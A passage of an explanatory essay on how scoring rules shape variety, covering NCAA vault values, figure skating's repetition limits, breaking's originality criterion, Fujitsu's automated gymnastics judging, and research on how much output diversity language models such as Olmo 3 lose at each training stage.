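Among the first four teams, the number of fulls fell from 19 out of 24 vaults to 16. These counts are a rough guide, since they come from the blogger's memory and cover only top teams. Still, the fall is in the expected direction, and its timing makes it likely that the rule caused at least part of it.

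Most of the new vaults were 1.5s, and the blogger doubted whether swapping a full for a 1.5 counted as variety. But the extra 0.05 also got Hunter Price of Oklahoma into the line-up with a front handspring vault that had never quite been good enough before. At the 2016 national final, according to FloGymnastics, Alabama's six vaults were three 1.5s, a full, a half and an Omelianchik, which is a half turn onto the table followed by a forward salto.

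The cut also created a small loophole, because a vault that differed from the Yurchenko half only slightly, in the timing of the turn, kept its 10.0. Balance Beam Situation complained that teams were using it to get extra value and "alleged variety". In August 2016, College Gym Fans' *NCAA Officially Addresses Vault Start Value Oversights* (2016) reported that the NCAA had lowered that vault to 9.95 as well. FIG's special repetition rules deal with the same problem of near-duplicates, but here it arose because the NCAA had lowered the value of only one of two similar skills.

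### How much did the cut cost?

The incentive was weaker than the rule implied. Balance Beam Situation's *Does It Pay to 1.5* (2016) followed 20 gymnasts who regularly performed the full on vault in both seasons. Their averages dropped by 0.030, less than the 0.050 expected if they had vaulted equally well each year.

The gymnasts with the best fulls lost roughly the whole amount, while several with weaker fulls lost almost nothing. Bridget Sloan's average fell from 9.943 to 9.888, for example, but Angi Cipra's only fell from 9.806 to 9.805. The blogger's explanation is that judges knew how to score a nearly perfect full, because 9.95 was now the highest score available. For a vault that deserved about 9.75, they had no such reference point and probably gave the score they were used to giving. Some of the gymnasts may also have improved between seasons, which would make the judges look more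 lenient than they were.

The blog also followed four gymnasts who switched from the full to the 1.5. Two scored higher than before and two scored lower, and their average score fell by about 0.005. They did about 0.025 better than the gymnasts who kept the full, but four is a tiny sample, and those who upgraded presumably had good reason to think they could.

At the 2016 national championship, 1.5s averaged 9.829 and fulls 9.803, including falls. Without falls, the average for 1.5s rose to 9.867, while the average for fulls didn't change. The 1.5 therefore scored slightly higher on average despite its extra risk, at least for the gymnasts who chose it. Other vaults averaged 9.821, so there was no sign that judges rewarded vaults for being unusual.

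### One favourite replaced another

The switch continued the following season, when Kelly (2017), in *Most Difficulty In The 2017 NCAA Super Six*, reported more 1.5s, along with some double-twisting Yurchenkos and a few rarer vaults in training. By 2026, the 1.5 had become the default. LSU Reveille, the student newspaper at Louisiana State University, reported that nine of the team's 13 vaulters competed it, while two others performed a front handspring vault with a piked salto and a half turn.

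The newspaper cites a count of 26 vaults that start from 10.0. None can start higher, so a gymnast gains nothing in start value by choosing a harder one, and her best choice is whichever she can perform with the smallest deductions. For someone who has already learned a Yurchenko full, that is often the 1.5. Kaliya Lincoln, a gymnast on the team, spent the autumn planning to compete a double-twisting Yurchenko but settled on the 1.5 because she was comfortable with it.

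FIG removed this weakness from elite scoring in 2006, when it abolished the maximum score. College gymnastics kept its maximum, so cutting the value of the Yurchenko full changed which vault was the easiest way to reach it.

Coaches disagree about whether the 1.5 deserves its 10.0. Adrian Burde of Florida stresses the risk, because the gymnast can't see the floor well before she lands. KJ Kindler of Oklahoma argues that a 1.5 gives a gymnast far more margin for error than a full. Fans are mostly bored, and some now want the NCAA to devalue the 1.5. One wrote that 95% of all vaults were fulls or 1.5s, though this was probably an exasperated guess rather than a count.

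Lowering the skill's value would probably make gymnasts switch again, perhaps to another shared favourite. A lower fixed value makes a skill equally less attractive to everyone, whether six gymnasts on a team perform it or only one. The cut may produce a mixture for a while because some gymnasts switch before others, and the 2016 line-ups were a little more varied. But if the value then stays the same for ten years, gymnasts have plenty of time to converge.

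### Limits on repeated jumps in figure skating

Figure skating has a rule against repetition that fans call the Zayak rule. Elaine Zayak won the 1982 world title with a free skate that included four triple toe loops. The sport's federation, the International Skating Union (ISU), then limited how often a skater could repeat a triple jump.

Before the 2026 changes, a skater could repeat at most two kinds of triple or quadruple jump in a free skate, once each, and only one of the two could be a quadruple. If neither attempt at a repeated jump was in a combination or sequence, the second earned 70% of its base value.

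The limit gives skaters a strong reason to learn different jumps. A skater who can do three kinds of triple can include at most five triples, one of each kind plus two repeats. To include a sixth, she has to learn a fourth kind. The limit must also reduce repetition within a program, because a skater who copied Zayak's four toe loops today would get no points for some of them.

Although the limit on repeated jumps encourages variety within a program, it could make different skaters' programs more alike. Jumps have only six standard take-offs, and a skater who wants to fill a program with valuable triples needs most of them. If the best skaters all learn the full set, their programs will contain much the same jumps, differing mainly in the order, the combinations and which two they repeat. No published study appears to compare the content of programs before and after the rule, so it's impossible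 to say how large either effect has been.

The rule counts a triple toe loop and a quadruple toe loop as different jumps, although they share a take-off. New requirements may narrow this gap. According to Golden Skate, a skating news site, a skater may now repeat a jump type at most three times, in addition to the existing repetition rules. If "type" refers to the take-off, as seems likely, a skater can no longer fill a program with toe loops that differ only in the number of rotations.

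The free skate also now includes a choreographic spin. Skaters need only three revolutions, on one or two blades, and can change feet as often as they like. The ISU's technical committee says this will give skaters more creative freedom. It might, since a loosely defined element leaves more room for choice than one with many required features, but the rule is too new to tell.

Another change concerns the Euler, a small jump that skaters use to link two others. Golden Skate reports that it earns no points from the 2026–27 season, though skaters may still use one in the free skate. Skaters now include it to make a better combination possible.

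In 2024, the ISU also announced that it had removed somersault jumps from its list of illegal elements, so skaters could perform them without a penalty from the following season (ISU, 2024). This makes more variety possible, but the increase may not last if many skaters add the same backflip.

Larger changes may follow. *Figure skating officials weigh major changes in rules, schedule* (Hersh) described proposals that could sharply reduce the number of jumps in singles events. In *ISU Congress 2026*, cocteautwin (2026), a forum user who followed the ISU's June 2026 congress, reported that officials would test major changes and collect feedback by 2028 before adopting any. If officials publish the test programs, researchers should be able to compare them with ordinary ones, which no one has done for the existing rules.

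### Originality as a judged criterion in breaking

Breaking, a dance style that made its Olympic debut at Paris 2024, brought back direct judging of originality. Two dancers took turns in a battle, improvising to music that a DJ chose. Nine judges compared them on technique, vocabulary, execution, musicality and originality, each weighted at 20%. Vocabulary covered the range of a dancer's moves, so repeating moves could hurt a dancer on that criterion as well as on originality.

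This system avoids two difficulties FIG had with its bonus. Judges only decide which dancer was more original, so they don't need to give originality an absolute score. They have also just watched the opponent, so they can easily notice copying. Breakers call copying "biting" and look down on it, whereas a gymnast can copy a rival's routine without anyone objecting.

But originality counted for only a fifth of the comparison. The Australian breaker Rachael Gunn, known as Raygun, said she couldn't beat her opponents at dynamic power moves, so she tried to be artistic and creative. Her routines, which included kangaroo-like hops, were unlike anyone else's. She lost all three of her battles without winning a single vote, although the head judge later defended her originality. A dancer who is far behind on technique and execution can't make up the gap with originality.

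One Olympic competition can't show whether the criterion made breaking more varied. Breakers valued originality long before the Olympics, so any variety in Paris may have come from the culture they learned in. There was no earlier Olympic event for comparison, and there won't be a later one soon because Los Angeles left breaking out of the 2028 program.

### What researchers have counted

Several studies have examined the content of gymnasts' routines, but most did not test the effect of a rule. The study that comes closest to measuring similarity is from rhythmic gymnastics, in which gymnasts perform with a hoop, ball, clubs or ribbon. *Dance steps, dynamic elements with rotation and throw and mastery elements* analysed 288 official difficulty forms, which list a routine's planned content, from the 2013 and 2014 World Cup events in Lisbon. The researchers divided the gymnasts into three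 groups by ranking and compared their use of different kinds of element. The best gymnasts' routines had some distinctive characteristics, but the researchers also found a high degree of similarity.

That supports the suspicion that elite routines look alike, but groups can average the same number of dance steps even if no two gymnasts perform the same ones. Both competitions also took place under the same code, so the study can't show whether a rule made the routines similar.

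Based on routines from the 2013 World Championships, *Individual Exercises in Rhythmic Gymnastics* suggests rewriting the composition requirements to favour variety. The study doesn't test whether new requirements would make routines more varied.

For *A Review on the Changes of the Evaluation*, Donti, Donti and Theodorakou recorded the beam and floor routines of finalists in women's artistic gymnastics at the 2012 Olympics and the 2013 World and European Championships. A new code took effect between the Olympics and the two championships, so the data allow a before-and-after comparison. However, the researchers were studying how different elements contributed to the difficulty score rather than how varied the routines were. Finalists also change between competitions, especially after an Olympics, when some of the best gymnasts retire or take a break. A difference between 2012 and 2013 could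 therefore come from the gymnasts as easily as from the code.

None of this work isolates the effect of a rule on how similar athletes' performances are. A better study would compare every pair of routines within a final, using finals from before and after a rule change. If two gymnasts each perform eight elements and share five of them, they perform 11 different elements between them, so their overlap is 5/11, or 45%. The study would average this overlap across all pairs and check whether it fell after the change. An apparatus that the rule didn't affect would serve as a control, since changes in the athletes or their training should show up there too.

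The result would depend on what counts as the same element. If a college gymnast moves from a Yurchenko full to a 1.5 while her teammate keeps the full, their overlap falls from 100% to zero when researchers compare vault numbers, but stays at 100% when they compare vault families. Researchers would need to report both measures, and perhaps ask spectators which one matches what they see.

For men's gymnastics, the D judges' reports to FIG should already contain much of the data needed to answer this question. The 1997 code required similar reports from the judges' technical assistants.

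## What can automated gymnastics judging recognise?

Since 2017, FIG and the Japanese technology company Fujitsu have been developing a computer system that tracks a gymnast's body, identifies elements and measures angles. It works from the code of points, so it can only identify skills that someone has already defined. As of late 2026, human judges still decide every score, and there is no sign that the system can assess artistry. Its limits with new skills and artistry matter because these are two of the main ways routines can differ.

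### From camera images to a named element

Fujitsu's early version used 3D sensors, and officials had to measure gymnasts' bodies during podium training. Cameras later replaced the sensors and made the measurements unnecessary, according to a FIG announcement quoted in *Fujitsu Judging Support System* (2023). Life.ru's *Международная федерация гимнастики хочет заменить судей на ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, reports four to eight cameras per apparatus.

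World Gymnastics' *AI Description* divides the rest of the process into two stages. In the first, a deep learning model trained on examples finds the gymnast's joints in the images and works out their coordinates. Repeating this throughout the routine produces a moving skeleton.

The second stage uses rules written by programmers, which describe each element's structure and the gymnastics code's conditions for recognising it. The software breaks the gymnast's movement into common motions and identifies an element as a particular combination of them. A straight-body Tkatchev from a clear hip circle, for example, would presumably consist of a clear hip circle, a release and a backward flight over the bar, with the hip angle distinguishing it from the piked version.

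Once the system has a skeleton, it can calculate angles and compare them with the code. A few degrees can change the score for a V-sit, in which the gymnast supports himself on his hands with his legs pointing straight up. According to FIG's *MAG NLT#01* (2025), a newsletter from the men's technical committee, he loses 0.1 if his legs are up to 15° short of vertical, loses 0.3 if they are between 15° and 30° short, and gets no credit for the element beyond 30°.

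Small errors in the skeleton can therefore have large effects. If the software places a knee 2 cm too low on a thigh 40 cm long, its measurement of the thigh's angle is off by about 3°. A V-sit that is 29° short, which should earn credit with a deduction, could then be measured as 32° short and earn nothing. A human judge could easily make a bigger mistake, but a judge who can't tell 29° from 32° may also be less inclined to refuse credit.

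Other requirements involve time. On rings, FIG lists five swings to handstand that satisfy a particular requirement, and all of them include a two-second hold. The skeleton is recorded over time, so software can work out when the gymnast stopped moving and for how long, but someone has to decide how much wobble still counts as stillness. For some turns on parallel bars, the gymnast must complete at least three quarters of the turn in flight before his first hand regrasps the bar. Checking this depends on both when his hand touches the bar and the angle of his body.

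The measurements don't always settle whether an element counts. World Gymnastics' *Element Recognition Criteria*, a guide for judges and coaches that draws on the system's output, warns that other execution factors can affect the decision.

### From Stuttgart to Rotterdam

The system made its official debut at the 2019 World Championships and took four years to reach every apparatus. World Gymnastics' *Judging Support System (JSS)* gives the main steps:

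| World Championships | What changed |
|---|---|
| Stuttgart 2019 | First official use, on rings, pommel horse and both vaults |
| Kitakyushu 2021 | Balance beam added |
| Liverpool 2022 | Horizontal bar and uneven bars added |
| Antwerp 2023 | Parallel bars and both floor exercises added, making all ten |
| Jakarta 2025 | Trial by supervisors on two apparatus |
| Rotterdam 2026 | Planned use by supervisors on all ten |

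FIG also tested automatic calculation of the D-score on vault at a smaller competition in Tokyo in 2020. Vault was a sensible place to start because the software has only one element to identify.

Fujitsu (2023) announced the system's introduction on all ten apparatus in Antwerp as a major milestone. However, the superior jury used the system's output only for blocked scores, which are held back for review, and for inquiries, in which a team challenges a difficulty score. Most routines involve neither, so they were scored without it.

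In its August 2025 newsletter, FIG's men's committee said it planned to expand the system's support for the D judges at the Jakarta championships. It also planned to run a final test there of "the Real Time judging system" before using it in competitions the following year. (FIG's wording doesn't make clear whether the real-time system was part of Fujitsu's.) World Gymnastics' history of the project describes a more modest trial, by supervisors on two apparatus.

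The larger step came in Rotterdam in October 2026, when, according to Life.ru, judges had access to the system's analysis on all ten apparatus for the first time, while people still set the final scores. Life.ru cites an interview that Morinari Watanabe, the federation's president, gave to The Athletic. World Gymnastics had planned for supervisors to use the system, so "judges" may not mean the panels that score each routine.

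Rick McCharles, a gymnastics coach who blogs about the sport, supports the project but objects to its effect in Rotterdam. In *Worlds 2026 Rotterdam Fujitsu Judging Support System Webinar Summary* (2026), he says the software can't analyse curved lines of the body. He also assumes that it led to harsher decisions about straight and piked positions, and that gymnasts lost credit for shapes judges had accepted weeks earlier. He calls this unethical and unfair, but gives no figures.

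His two complaints may be connected. A skeleton made of straight lines between joints represents an arched back only crudely, so software might mistake a gentle curve through the body for a bend at the hips. The software may also have been right, and earlier judges generous. Someone would have to compare the measurements with video of the disputed elements to find out.

Hardy Fink, a judging expert, was also worried after attending the championships. According to McCharles's *A Cautionary Look at the Fujitsu Judging Support System* (2026), he sent the federation's decision makers a long list of concerns and suggested improvements.

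Watanabe wants to go much further. McCharles quotes him in *Watanabe* (2026) as saying, "Our dream is to have no judges, only computers and AI awarding scores." According to the account of the interview with The Athletic, people would still handle some disputed cases. Watanabe hopes to use the system at the 2028 Olympics, after failing to get it into the Tokyo and Paris Games. He blames the International Olympic Committee's contract with Omega, the Swiss watchmaker, which has exclusive rights to timing and scoring until 2032.

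One of his arguments for AI is the women's floor final in Paris. Jordan Chiles of the United States moved from fifth to third when an inquiry added 0.1 to her score, then lost the bronze medal because her team had filed the inquiry four seconds late. A Swiss court has since sent the case back for reconsideration. Automatic recognition might have given her the right score at once, making an inquiry unnecessary, but it couldn't have resolved the argument over the deadline.

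### How accurate are the system and the judges?

World Gymnastics says the system's angles and distances are "more accurate than the human eye", but gives no error rate. Nobody seems to have published how often the software identifies the same element as an expert panel, or how many degrees its angle measurements are typically off. These would be separate results, since software could measure a hip angle perfectly and still apply the wrong rule to it.

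More is known about human judges. Hugues Mercier, whose company analyses judges' scores for FIG, has worked on the problem for more than a decade. He and Sandro Heiniger built a statistical model using scores from competitions between 2013 and 2016. The model compares a judge's error with the usual error for that apparatus and quality of performance, so that judges with difficult assignments don't look worse than those with easy ones.

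The size of a normal judging error varies widely between apparatus. In *Judging the judges*, a 2023 interview with Olympics.com, Mercier says an error of 0.3 or 0.4 is "completely normal" for a pommel horse routine that deserves an execution score of 7.5, but giving a vault 9.5 instead of 9.1 would be an outrageous mistake. Judges also disagree more about mediocre routines than about outstanding ones, because there are more errors to notice and more ways to interpret them.

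FIG reduces the effect of these errors by using several judges and separating them so that they don't confer. Suppose seven judges each have a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.3, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The average of the middle three scores then has a typical error of about 0.13. A machine would have to beat the panel, which is much harder than beating a single judge. But 0.13 is still more than the value of an extra difficulty letter, and averaging doesn't help if all seven judges miss the same fault because it happens too fast to see.

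A computer should have an advantage late in the day. World Gymnastics points out that the system doesn't get tired, and qualification at the 2023 World Championships ran for 10 to 12 hours a day. The effect of fatigue on scores is less certain. Some earlier studies had found one, but Mercier said in 2023 that his data weren't yet rich enough to measure it, and planned to look again after the Paris Olympics. He considered judging excellent overall.

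The best comparison would treat the machine as an extra judge and use Mercier's method to evaluate it against the panel on each apparatus. This would show whether the machine is most useful on pommel horse, where human judges have the most trouble. The comparison would have to cover whole execution scores, because a system that measures angles well may still miss faults that a judge would see.

### What people in the sport expected

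In *Computerised Gymnastics Judging Scoring System Implementation*, Allen, Fenton and Parry interviewed nine people, including current and former international gymnasts, coaches, two judges and a press relations manager. The computerised system was new at the time, and FIG still hoped to use it in Tokyo. Nine people can't represent a sport, and they mostly described expectations rather than experience, but they knew the existing judging system well.

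Nearly all the participants had seen or experienced what they considered an injustice in judging. Several believed that scores rise in later rounds. One former gymnast suspected that judges sometimes deduct for errors they remember from a gymnast's earlier performances. She or he also said that a gymnast's place in the team order can affect the score, and thought this wouldn't matter with a computer because it would score the routine without using the gymnast's identity. The judges complained about their workload. One described starting at six in the morning and having to concentrate until ten at night, two days in a row.

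The participants mostly welcomed the technology as a way to make scores fairer and easier to explain. Only two questioned its accuracy. More were worried about what it would leave out. Six said a computer could judge only certain aspects of gymnastics, and five, including both judges, feared that gymnasts would lose their individual flair. The press relations manager asked whether the sport would create "robots that are doing everything perfectly".

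Another participant asked which version of a skill the computer would use for comparison. Gymnasts learn and perform the same skill in different ways, and the participant compared each gymnast's way to a fingerprint. If the software works well only for the most common technique, a gymnast who uses an unusual but legal one could lose credit. A team leader thought coaches might then teach the version that the computer "picks up better". Gymnasts would still perform the same elements, but their techniques would vary less.

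Most participants, however, did not expect the system to change training. Allen and colleagues report no measurements that could show whether it would, and an interview study could hardly have produced them.

### What happens to a skill that isn't in the code?

World Gymnastics explains how the system matches movements to listed elements, but not how it handles an unlisted one. Judging by the design, the first stage should still find the gymnast's joints, though perhaps less reliably if the body position was rare in its training images. The second stage would have no definition to match, so it might report no element or the most similar listed one, depending on how Fujitsu wrote the software.

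The second outcome would be worse, because judges who get no name know to look for themselves, but they might accept a plausible wrong name and give the value of an easier skill.

Whether software can recognise a new skill depends largely on how much the skill differs from known ones. Most of the women's elements that FIG approved in early 2026 combined familiar parts, such as a known release with an extra full turn. Software that already recognises both parts might describe the movement correctly before it has a name, and a programmer might need only one new rule to add it. A skill that began with an unfamiliar way of leaving the bar would be harder, because the software would not already recognise that part. The system is therefore probably best suited to the small variations that gymnasts already produce most often.

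For now, gymnasts who invent elements shouldn't lose any points because of this. Officials rate a new element before the gymnast performs it in competition, and human judges decide whether to give credit. Under full automation, someone would have to enter the provisional rating and a definition of the movement in the short time before the competition. Otherwise, the gymnast would have to rely on officials to treat her new skill as one of the disputed cases that Watanabe wants to leave to people.

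Reward models are also less reliable on unfamiliar text, but they score every response, so they have no equivalent of an unnamed element. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models Under Distribution Shift*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested how well a reward model predicted preferences when the text differed from its training data. Its accuracy dropped, and unfamiliar responses affected it more than unfamiliar prompts. An original answer may therefore get a score that is much too low or much too high, with no sign that the score is unreliable. A low score discourages the policy from giving good unusual answers, while a high one can train it to repeat a strange answer that nobody wants. In gymnastics, a committee studies the video before confirming a new skill's value, but ordinary RLHF has no such review between scoring and training.

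### Can it assess artistry?

The system identifies elements, shows the gymnast from several angles and gives numerical measurements. Nothing in World Gymnastics' descriptions of the system suggests that it scores artistry. Allen and colleagues report that Fujitsu acknowledges the system can't judge every aspect of the sport.

Some people want judging to stay partly subjective. McCharles wants computers to measure qualities such as height, distance and alignment, and people to judge artistry and crowd appeal. Kim Tanskanen, an elite coach from Finland, told MIT Technology Review, in an article reprinted by Government Technology, that removing all the subjectivity would take away the fun of the sport.

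But the code judges some aspects of artistry by specific rules rather than taste. FIG's men's committee found that gymnasts on floor were performing poor transitions in the corners or repeating the same one in every corner. It introduced a small deduction for "lack of artistry" if a gymnast uses only simple steps there. From January 2026, he also loses 0.3 points unless all his corner transitions are different.

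Software could probably check both rules if it had a definition of a simple step and a way to decide when two transitions are the same, which is the near-duplicate problem again. These checks wouldn't show whether the transitions suit the music, which only women's floor has, or whether anyone enjoys watching them. If FIG wanted to automate the judging of artistry, it might be tempted to write more rules like these because software can check them. Gymnasts could then include every artistic feature on the list and still perform very similar choreography.

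### Could exact measurement make routines safer?

The automated judging system might lead gymnasts to choose easier skills, but this is conjecture. No published data appear to show how it has affected the content of routines.

The argument depends on small errors that judges currently miss. One extra small error cancels the advantage of an E element over a D if the judges deduct for it. If a gymnast always makes that error on the E and human judges deduct for it half the time, she gains 0.05 on average by choosing the E. If software catches the error every time, she gains nothing, and even a slight extra risk of falling makes the D the better choice.

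This would matter across the sport only if judges miss more errors on hard elements than on easy ones. That is plausible, and Watanabe argues that modern skills have become too complex for the human eye to catch every small deviation. If judges miss just as many errors on easy skills, more exact measurement would lower everyone's execution score without changing which skill is the better choice.

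Stricter measurement of body shape could also cause a gymnast to break the rule against repetition. She might plan a straight-body salto and a piked version of the same skill as separate elements. If the judges decide from the software's measurements that her straight version was piked, the two could count as the same element, and she would lose one element's entire difficulty value. She could reasonably leave out the riskier version to avoid this.

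Automated judging may also have the opposite effect. A gymnast who is unsure whether judges will recognise a difficult skill may leave it out, and more predictable decisions would make it easier to take the risk. In *Judging Support System Co-development with FIG*, Fujitsu offers gymnasts the same system for training that it uses at the World Championships. One gymnast interviewed by Allen and colleagues thought the system could help gymnasts decide whether to add a new skill or an extra turn, because it would show whether the attempt would earn credit. It might not show this for a skill that isn't in the software.

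The Rotterdam championships alone won't settle this, because gymnasts had little chance to plan routines around a system that was new to most of the judging. The federation also extended it to all ten apparatus at once, so none can serve as a control. Researchers could instead follow gymnasts who compete both under the system and in domestic competitions without it, and check whether they choose easier elements when the system is in use.

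## How much variety do language models lose in training, and at which stage?

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety a family of language models called Olmo 3 lost in training. They took copies from different stages of training, gave each copy the same prompt 16 times and compared the answers. The two fully trained versions kept only about a third of the original model's variety in meaning. Most of the loss came during supervised fine-tuning, before the training used any preferences or rewards.

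### How to measure variety

The simplest measures of variety count distinct word sequences. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain six pairs of neighboring words, four of them distinct. "Time is a river" and "Time flows like a river" contain seven pairs, six of them distinct. The second two sentences score as more varied, even though they express the same idea and the first two don't. Counts like this measure lexical diversity, or variety in wording.

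Researchers measure semantic diversity, or variety in meaning, by comparing the responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The distance between two responses is 1 minus the similarity of their embeddings, and the diversity score is the average distance over all pairs.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different responses. In the simplest case, any two responses count as either identical or completely unrelated. If three of four responses use a river metaphor and the fourth uses a thief, the two groups have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is exp(−0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25), or about 1.75.

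| Four metaphors about time | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Four rivers | 0 | 1 |
| Three rivers, one thief | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Two rivers, two thieves | 0.67 | 2 |
| Four unrelated images | 1 | 4 |

Real responses to one prompt are partly similar, so the calculation replaces the shares with the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, divided by the number of responses. The result is no longer a count of ideas. If 16 stories were all at a distance of 0.2 from one another, their Vendi score would be about 2.7, even though they wouldn't form groups.

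### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks, including summarization, mathematics, programming, story writing and questions about contested topics. One was the base model, which had no training beyond the initial stage. The other 12 descend from it along three lines:

- For the Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, developers began with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference training with DPO came next, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.
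- The Instruct models answer directly. Developers took the fine-tuned Think model, fine-tuned it again on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, and then applied the same two later stages.
- The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table gives the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of what the base model had.

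| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7% | 93% |

The 38% for Instruct is a net loss, because its second round of fine-tuning started from a model that had already lost 62% of its variety and restored some of what was lost.

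Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct mainly to the data, because two teachers give a model a narrower range of answers to imitate than several sources do. The explanation is plausible, but nobody fine-tuned the base model directly on the broader data, so it's unclear how much variety that would have preserved. The two lines also ended with nearly the same variety, which suggests that the broader data mostly delayed the loss.

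### Is reward training the main culprit?

In Olmo 3, fine-tuning removed more variety than the later training stages did, and reinforcement learning by itself removed little. Many researchers have blamed reward training for the sameness of language models, and Kirk and colleagues gave them good reason in 2023 when they found that RLHF reduced variety. But their comparison started from the fine-tuned model, so it couldn't show how much variety fine-tuning had already removed.

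However, the reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 used checkable rewards instead of a learned model of human preferences, so it was not RLHF. In the Think line, it also had no KL penalty. The closest stage to RLHF was preference training with DPO, which reduced variety more than fine-tuning did on some tasks. When the Instruct models summarized news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, fine-tuning had removed 20% of the base model's variety, and preference training removed another 53%.

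The RL-Zero models may also have kept their variety partly because training changed them little. They received no reward for stories, and their stories were about as good as the base model's. On school-level math problems, they got 50–61% right on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. Rewards did narrow responses on some of the tasks they covered. On the same math problems, the final stage of Instruct's training removed 37% of the base model's variety.

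Supervised fine-tuning can also pass on a loss of variety that reinforcement learning caused in another model. DeepSeek-R1, one of Think's two teachers, had been trained with reinforcement learning. If that made its answers more alike, a student that imitated them would become less varied without any reinforcement learning of its own. To find out how much of the 62% began with the teachers, researchers would have to compare them with their own base models.

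So the Olmo results rule out a simple version of the claim, that a model loses variety only when training starts to score its answers. They don't show how much variety a learned reward model removes, or why rewarding preferred answers would reduce variety at all.

### Better stories that are more alike

The base model's output was most varied in story writing, where it had a Vendi score of 6.9. The finished Think and Instruct models scored about 2.6. The average distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and most of that drop happened during supervised fine-tuning in both model lines.

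The stories also got much better. GPT-4.1 mini, another language model, preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Its judgments may differ from a human reader's, but a result this lopsided probably reflects a real improvement. It compared stories one pair at a time, so it couldn't mark a story down for resembling others by the same model.

While the stories grew closer in meaning, their wording became more varied. For Think, the measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Part of this rise may come from less repetition within each story, because the measure pools all 16 stories and doesn't separate phrases repeated within one story from phrases shared between stories. Either way, a developer who checked only for repeated phrases could conclude that training had made the model more varied.

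The trained models' stories weren't copies of one another, either. Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier to check whether responses supported or contradicted each other, and these stories still contradicted each other slightly more often than they agreed. One would expect this if the characters and events differed but the stories were otherwise similar.

### Which losses are useful?

Part of the lost variety was wrong answers. On the school-level math problems, the base model got about 8.5 of its 16 answers right, while the trained models got about 15.

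To separate this benefit from other losses, Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance between all responses, then measured it again using only the correct ones. If training reduced the first distance by 0.10 and the second by 0.06, then 60% of the loss would be narrowing among correct answers. They could do this for six tasks:

| Task | Share of the loss found among correct answers |
|---|---|
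| Instructions with checkable requirements | 83% |
| Three sets of math problems | 57–64% |
| Short programming problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | Less than 10% |

Even a loss of variety among correct answers is often harmless. Someone who needs a math problem solved once doesn't care that the model would solve it the same way the next 15 times.

The loss of variety matters more to someone who samples many answers and combines them. If the base model answers each of the school-level problems 16 times and the most common answer is chosen, its accuracy rises by 24 percentage points. Think gains just 0.4 points, because its answers nearly always agree. Think is still more accurate, since it starts at 93% and the base model starts at 56%. But variety can change which model is better when a program can test every attempt. On HumanEval, Think solves 87.7% of problems on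 the first try and Instruct solves 81.2%, but with 16 tries Instruct solves 98.2% and Think 95.7%.

Taking the most common answer can also lower accuracy, as it did for every model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions.

Stories and contested questions have no list of correct answers, so the method can't separate useful from harmful losses there. Karouzos and colleagues worry most about these tasks. On PRISM, which includes questions about values and controversial topics, Think lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity. Such a model could give millions of users much the same perspective on questions that reasonable people disagree on. But the measurements show only how far the responses spread, not which views disappeared. A model that adopted one tone and format could lose most of its semantic diversity and still express several opinions.

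### Is the variety gone, or just hidden?

A model that gives the same view by default might still give others when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this with questions about everyday decisions, each offering two reasonable actions, such as one that favors personal independence and one that favors loyalty to a group. They trained copies of three models toward one side or the other on six such cultural values.

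The models soon chose the trained side on nearly every question that didn't specify a view, including questions about work and family, topics the training had left out. Dierking and colleagues call this default collapse. With more training, the models also became worse at giving the opposite answer when the prompt asked for it. Both effects appeared with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF, which is further evidence that rewards alone are not the cause.

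To check whether the models had understood the request and refused it, Dierking and colleagues asked them which of the two answers matched a described view. The models increasingly got this wrong too, and outright refusal explained only a small share of the failures. The damage was reversible with a little extra training on these recognition questions. Llama-3.1 went from almost never following the requested view to following it on more than 90% of questions, while mostly keeping its trained default. The recovery may have been less complete than it looked, because the recognition prompts closely resembled the original ones.

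These experiments used deliberately one-sided training. Developers of deployed models combine many objectives, so their models may lose less flexibility. The results still show that variety can be hard to recover with a prompt even when training hasn't erased it.

Simply prompting models to be creative has had mixed success. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, then tried five rewordings of the request. One told the model it was a poet known for startling images who avoids clichés. The strongest rewordings reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the responses that could be classified. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. Prompts seem to be better at making the most common idea less frequent than at producing many new ones.

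Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's answers were similar because the model reasons before answering. They suppressed the reasoning and concluded that this did not restore variety. That holds for most of their tasks, but summarization looks like an exception. On Reddit posts, the average distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Summary quality fell sharply without reasoning, so some of the recovered variety may simply come from bad summaries.

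### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang and colleagues compared 25 models' responses to the same open-ended requests and found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs of models. The similarity between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from competing companies in different countries, was 0.81. Both models used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of phone cases.

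The lower end of that range is no higher than the usual similarity between responses that express different ideas to the same prompt. Another of Jiang and colleagues' tests avoids this problem by comparing the models with one another. For each request, they pooled 1,250 responses (50 from each model) and picked out the 50 that were most alike. Those 50 would all come from one model if every model had its own distinct style. If it made no difference which model wrote a response, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate, they would come from about 22. On average, they came from about eight, so the models clearly overlap but are far from interchangeable.

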